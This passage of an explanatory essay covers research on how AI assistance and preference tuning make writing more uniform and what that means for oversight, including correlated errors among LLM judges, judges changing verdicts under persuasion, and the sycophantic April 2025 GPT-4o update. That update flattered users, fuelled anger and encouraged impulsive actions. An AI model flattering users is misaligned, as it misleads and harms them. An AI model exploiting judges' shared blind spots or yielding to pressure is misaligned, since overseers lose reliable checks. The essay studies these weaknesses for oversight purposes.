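The loss also depends on how many people use the same assistant. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, calculate the average difference between two people's work when a share *x* of them use it:

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*_alone + *x*² *D*_assisted + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*_between

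The three *D* terms are the average differences between two unassisted pieces, between two assisted pieces, and between one of each. If people without help tell ten coffee jokes equally often, two of them will tell different jokes 90% of the time. Now imagine an assistant that gives everyone the mugging joke, which is not one of the ten. If one person in eleven uses it, the chance that two people tell different jokes rises to 91%, because the mugging joke is now an eleventh joke, as common as the others. If half use it, the chance falls to 72.5%, and if everyone does, it falls to zero. The first users can therefore add variety, although the same assistant would reduce it once most people used it.

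### Essays with a base model and a tuned one

Most experiments on this question use only finished assistants. The closest test of tuning itself is in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics, including the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay. Each request brought up five possible continuations, and writers could reject them all.

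Padmakumar and He used a language model to reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of each list overlapped with the others on the same topic.

| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of text written by the model | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |
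| Similarity among the five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

(The second row depends on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but the tuned model had the lowest share at every threshold tested.)

Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than the others, while the base model made no significant difference. Writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from either model, so heavier use of the tuned one can't explain the result. The text that writers typed themselves was about equally varied with either model. The extra similarity came mainly from the text the tuned model contributed.

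Essays written with the model's help were about 8% more similar to one another than essays written alone. That is a small effect, but the model supplied only a third of the text. Writing would presumably lose more variety when people copy whole answers.

This experiment doesn't isolate preference tuning either. Text-davinci-003 was trained with SFT as well as RLHF, and it probably started from a newer base model than davinci. The significance tests for similarity also treat the essays as independent, although each writer wrote about eight.

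### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser measured the individual gain and the collective loss. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each writer to be offered no story ideas from GPT-4, one idea, or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, without knowing at first which writers had been offered ideas.

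| Change from writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means that the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. The increases in similarity are small on their 100-point scale, but they equal roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unassisted stories covered.

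The ideas helped most the writers who scored low on a creativity test, which asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. With access to five ideas, these writers produced stories that were up to 10.7% more novel and were rated up to 26.6% better written. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, so the ideas brought the two groups to about the same level.

A later extension, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), suggests that accepting help doesn't have to cause the narrowing. It used ten personas to generate 300 plots for writers to work from, and the resulting stories were as varied as those of people who wrote alone.

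The results also depend on who writes the final version. Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work on short stories and on hypotheses about strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. Copying the model's answer improved quality and reduced effort the most, but it also reduced variety the most. The model's published explanations for the missing stars all involve dark matter, while people suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied.

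People may not make that effort without a reason. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports randomised trials in which 200 people wrote a short story and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini, and most of that half asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). The drafts were strikingly alike, and stories often began with "I woke up". Participants recovered much but not all of the variety by editing the drafts and asking for changes.

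Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among people using AI, those with the originality bonus copied less of its text and wrote more varied pitches, though the technical quality was modestly lower. The story trial found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. People get no bonus for originality in a thank-you note, so they probably copy most readily when they make small everyday requests. If so, these experiments may understate the loss of variety in ordinary use. Experience with AI is unlikely to solve the problem, because the more experienced participants relied more heavily on its suggestions and produced more similar work.

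### The average effect

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect size as *d* = 0.334, which means the average rose by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more similar to other people's work than a random unassisted piece 59% of the time. Without any effect, the figure would be 50%.

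The effect was larger when people proposed ideas for a defined problem than when they did very open-ended exercises, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. A request for gift ideas seems closer to a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. There were signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, but both results rest on few studies.

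An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger fall in diversity, 0.86 standard deviations, but it used only six comparisons, so the newer figure is more reliable. It also found that people working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for creativity than people working alone. This gain doesn't cancel out the loss of diversity, even though it is close in size to the newer estimate of that loss, because creativity scores measure how good each piece is, while diversity measures how much the pieces differ.

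### When models polish people's own writing

Many users know what they want to say and only ask an assistant to improve the wording. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts to see how this affects style. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. It combines trends over time, which can't establish a cause, with experiments in which models rewrote existing texts.

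The researchers tracked the variance in writing complexity, or how widely texts spread around the average, in Reddit stories, local news and abstracts of computer science papers. In all three, variance began to fall or fell faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among abstracts, it was already falling before then. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, also mentions an immediate shock, but the published figures show a significant sudden drop only for news.

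Increases in AI-written text predicted later decreases in variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news. The result for stories is weak evidence because that test looked back over 20 months, and ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. They report significant reductions in variance of 21% to 50%. In the main results, variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and text type. It rose by 23% in one, when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts.

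The rewrites seem to have kept most of the content, since 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But these scores compare embeddings of whole texts, so they could miss changes in particular claims.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer a writer's traits from their text. The researchers trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, gender and personality from people's original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The classifiers' F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For gender, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Random guessing would score 0.495, so the classifier lost just over a third of its advantage over guessing. For age group, it lost about 85% of that advantage.

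Some of this drop may be due only to the classifiers having been trained on a different kind of text. Classifiers trained on rewritten texts might find clues that these ones missed. The rewrites also made authors seem older, more often male, more often Democratic and less empathetic than they were.

That loss of information helps someone who doesn't want an employer to guess their age, but sounding less empathetic is a drawback for someone writing to a grieving friend, even if every sentence is better written. Preference tuning may have contributed to these changes, but the experiments can't show how much, because all three models were finished assistants.

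### What users get in return

Quality is the first reason to accept more similar answers. The judge model used by Karouzos and colleagues preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. The judge may favor the tuned models' style, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. For someone who wants one bedtime story, a good story that resembles the ones other people get is much better than an original one that stops making sense halfway through.

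The base model is a weak comparison, since hardly anyone would use it to write stories. A fairer comparison would be an equally good assistant that gave different people different stories. The experiments with varied personas and with requests for several answers suggest that users can get much of the quality with less sameness. Better quality therefore justifies tuning as a whole, but it doesn't show that the loss of variety was necessary.

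Weaker writers have more to gain from these changes than people who already write well. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of workplace research, describes AI as both a creative equalizer and a creative homogenizer. Someone who struggles to write a polite complaint in a second language may care far more about being understood than about sounding different from everyone else. People who already write well may lose a style that their readers liked.

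Users also benefit from predictable answers. Someone who has found a request that produces a clear shopping list every week doesn't want the format to change unexpectedly. A teacher who tries out a question about fractions before a lesson wants pupils who ask the same question to get a similar explanation. However, a model that consistently writes too much would waste these users' time each time they ask.

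### When sameness costs nothing

When a question has one correct answer, such as a unit conversion or a spelling, assistants giving the same answer harms users only if that answer is wrong. A user who checks a wrong answer with a friend may get the same mistake from the friend's assistant.

Similarity between answers also matters little when each answer goes to a different person who needs only one. A landlord who receives a standard email about a broken boiler doesn't care that thousands of other landlords have received similar ones. The same is true of a reminder about a dental appointment, a polite refusal of an invitation or a recipe for plain pancakes. Many everyday requests are like this, so a large measured fall in diversity can do very little harm.

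Similar answers become a problem when one person receives many of them, or when an answer is valuable partly because it differs from the others. An employer reading 200 cover letters will find it harder to compare applicants if the letters all make the same points in the same tone. A couple reading their wedding cards may notice that six friends sent the same message. Recommendations can also get worse as more people follow them. If an assistant sends every visitor to the same small restaurant, the advice may be useless once the restaurant is full.

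## What the changes mean for oversight

Oversight means finding out what a model does and whether its answers are right. People do this by sampling a model repeatedly, comparing its answers, using other models to grade them, and testing new versions before release. Uniform answers could make some of these checks less informative, but might also make a change in behaviour easier to notice.

### When a model agrees with itself

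A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting any question right on each try, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The majority of 15 tries will be right 79% of the time. A second model gets the same 60% of questions right every time and the rest wrong, so voting doesn't improve its accuracy. If the first model's chance of a right answer were 40% on every question, voting would lower its accuracy to 21%.

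Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect of voting on Olmo 3, using 16 answers to each question:

| Task | Model | First answer right | Majority right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Base | 56.0% | 80.4% | +24.4 |
| | Think | 93.0% | 93.4% | +0.4 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | Base | 16.4% | 36.0% | +19.6 |
| | Think | 15.8% | 29.4% | +13.6 |
| | Instruct | 18.0% | 21.0% | +3.0 |
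| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | −1.4 |
| | Think | 8.6% | 6.9% | −1.7 |

The Think model had little room to improve by voting on school mathematics, though Karouzos and colleagues attribute the seemingly dramatic contrast there to its near-identical answers. Its single answers were already right 93% of the time, and every model they tested solved only 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, so voting could add at most about 4 points. A single answer from the Think model was also much more reliable than a vote among 16 from the base model, so tuning has made the vote largely unnecessary for someone who just wants the right answer.

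The program task is a fairer test because the three models start from similar accuracy, and the tuned models do gain less from voting there. The same is true on algebra, where an RL-Zero model and the Think model (answering without reasoning first) were each right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were more varied, and 7 for the Think model.

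Preference tuning seems to be part of the reason voting helps less. On the program task, the Instruct model's first answer was right about as often before DPO (32.4%) as after it (32.9%), but the gain from voting fell from 11.1 points to 7.1. After DPO, the model found the right output at least once on more of the problems (84.5%, up from 73.6%), but that output won the vote less often.

Voting lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues say that a collapsed model amplifies the error when its most common answer is wrong. Their figures give this little support, since voting hurt the base model nearly as much. Out of 817 questions, the base model got about 11 fewer right with voting, and the Think model about 14 fewer. Voting fails whenever a misconception is the most common answer, which can happen with or without tuning.

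People also use disagreement between a model's answers to the same question as a warning that it is guessing. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions, ten answers from a tuned model all had the same meaning. A method that looks for disagreement gives all those questions the same score, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The share of questions whose answers all had the same meaning was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. Liu attributes the rise to alignment, though supervised fine-tuning may explain part of it.

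On questions where all the answers agreed, token probabilities still helped a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance. But *Jagged Judges* points out that many developers of leading models no longer give users those probabilities. The model's hedges are a poor substitute because they hardly distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

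Asking a different model should help if the two models make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make different mistakes and whether judges favour models that resemble them.

Measuring resemblance takes some care, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

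*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities each model assigns to the options.

They then had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlations between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%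 to 41%).

This can happen without favouritism. A judge model with no answer key has to rely on its own training, so if it learned the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Either way, the marks are too high in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among those from the same developer or with the same architecture. Both studies compared existing models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they can't show that tuning caused the similar mistakes.

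Developers often try to get around the faults of one judge by using a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel provides. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges from seven model families classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

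Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Panels of people looked more independent than the models, with ten people equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That comparison is biased in people's favour because the majority view defined the correct answer. But the nine models were also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a set of paired answers where the correct choice didn't depend on a vote.

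A newer study suggests that the overlap is greater among the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better answer in the same 400 pairs from RewardBench 2:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
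| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using judges from three different companies did not make their errors independent. On a second dataset, about safety, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, and the panel's majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for its average member.

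Faulty reference answers could account for some of the correlation on RewardBench 2. Suppose that 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and that three excellent judges make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. Each judge would appear to be right 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because the benchmark would usually mark all three wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues checked that random label errors made little difference for the small models, but those models make so many mistakes that the check is weak evidence about the best ones. Kohli avoided this benchmark because language models helped produce some of its labels.

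Shared errors among judges are well documented, but the idea that preference tuning causes them is still a conjecture. Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges further with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But these models had already been through instruction tuning, and the extra training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, so the result can't show what the original tuning did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists several possible causes that its data can't separate, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters.

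Correlated judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. The effective number of judges measures how much information is lost to correlation, but it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. In the table, the panel with the highest effective number was not the most accurate.

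*Jagged Judges* tested how often nine leading models changed a verdict when someone challenged it. The size of the panel's initial majority was a better predictor of which verdicts would hold than repeated answers from one judge (average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42 in absolute value). These correlations concern whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is right. A unanimous panel is therefore less reassuring than it looks, but a split one is still a good reason to ask a person.

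### An update that passed its tests

Pre-release tests mainly check a model's abilities and dangers, so they can miss changes in how it answers everyday requests. They missed the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI described in two accounts.

OpenAI combined the update's changes, including the new reward based on users' clicks, and then tested the result. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to the model at length, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in normal use.

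None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers sensed that something was off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers from the evaluations and the user trial rather than on these impressions.

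The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problems were clear. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that day OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the new reward, which would have been the best test of whether that reward was responsible.

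The A/B test also had a weakness that OpenAI doesn't spell out. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well on such a test. The test could therefore miss a flaw that the training had encouraged, much as judges can miss flaws they share with the models they assess.

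One fair reading of the episode is that OpenAI's oversight lacked one test, which is easy to add. OpenAI said it would include sycophancy in its release checks, let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. Users also noticed the problem within days in ordinary use.

But a new test covers only a habit that someone has already thought of. A test for flattery wouldn't have caught ChatGPT's later habit of mentioning goblins. The flattery was also discovered quickly because the change was large and sudden. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. If answers became slightly longer or more cautious with every version, users might never complain about any one update. That is speculation, but a developer could check for such gradual changes by comparing the current model with one from a year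 earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor.

### Whether uniform behaviour makes faults easier to spot

Predictable behaviour could also help the people who check models. If an assistant nearly always tells the mugging joke, a tester will notice when an update makes it tell others. If it already tells fifty different jokes, the tester might attribute a new one to chance.

This argument has some statistical support. Suppose an assistant departs from its usual joke 1% of the time, and an update raises that to 11%. Testers would need roughly 85 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate rose from 45% to 55%, they would need about 390. A ten-point change is therefore much easier to detect when the original habit was steady, but only if testers know what to count, and in the GPT-4o case they weren't counting flattery.

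Uniformity can also hide rare faults. Suppose tuning cuts the frequency of a harmful answer from 10% to 0.1%. Users are much better off, but a tester who samples 100 answers would almost certainly see the fault before tuning and have only about a 10% chance of seeing it afterwards. Across a million requests, the model would still give about 1,000 harmful answers. A fault that is part of the model's usual behaviour, such as a misconception it repeats every time, can also go unnoticed because no answer stands out.

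A direct test of whether predictability helps oversight would compare two versions of a model that are equally accurate but differ in how varied their answers are. Researchers could plant the same fault in both, such as recommending one brand of coffee in 5% of answers, and give testers the same number of samples from each. If testers found the fault more often in the uniform version without raising more false alarms, that would be evidence that predictability helps. The test should also cover faults that appear only in unusual situations, because a model that is consistent in routine tests may not be elsewhere.

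*Jagged Judges* offers indirect evidence on that last point. The nine judges changed their verdicts only 2% to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, added irrelevant text or changed the order of two arguments. They changed them 25% to 71% of the time under repeated scripted challenges, and 62% to 91% of the time when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation. Most of the changes were for the worse. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, which raised the rates for scripted challenges, at least in the one dataset where they checked.

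Verdicts that a judge repeated reliably on a given question were also more likely to survive a challenge. But a model's overall consistency was a poor guide to how well it would hold up under pressure. Trivial changes altered Claude 4.6 Opus's verdict 2% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine models, but sustained pressure changed it 44% of the time, making the model the fourth easiest to persuade. All nine were finished assistants, so the study can't show whether tuning widened the gap between routine consistency and behaviour under pressure.
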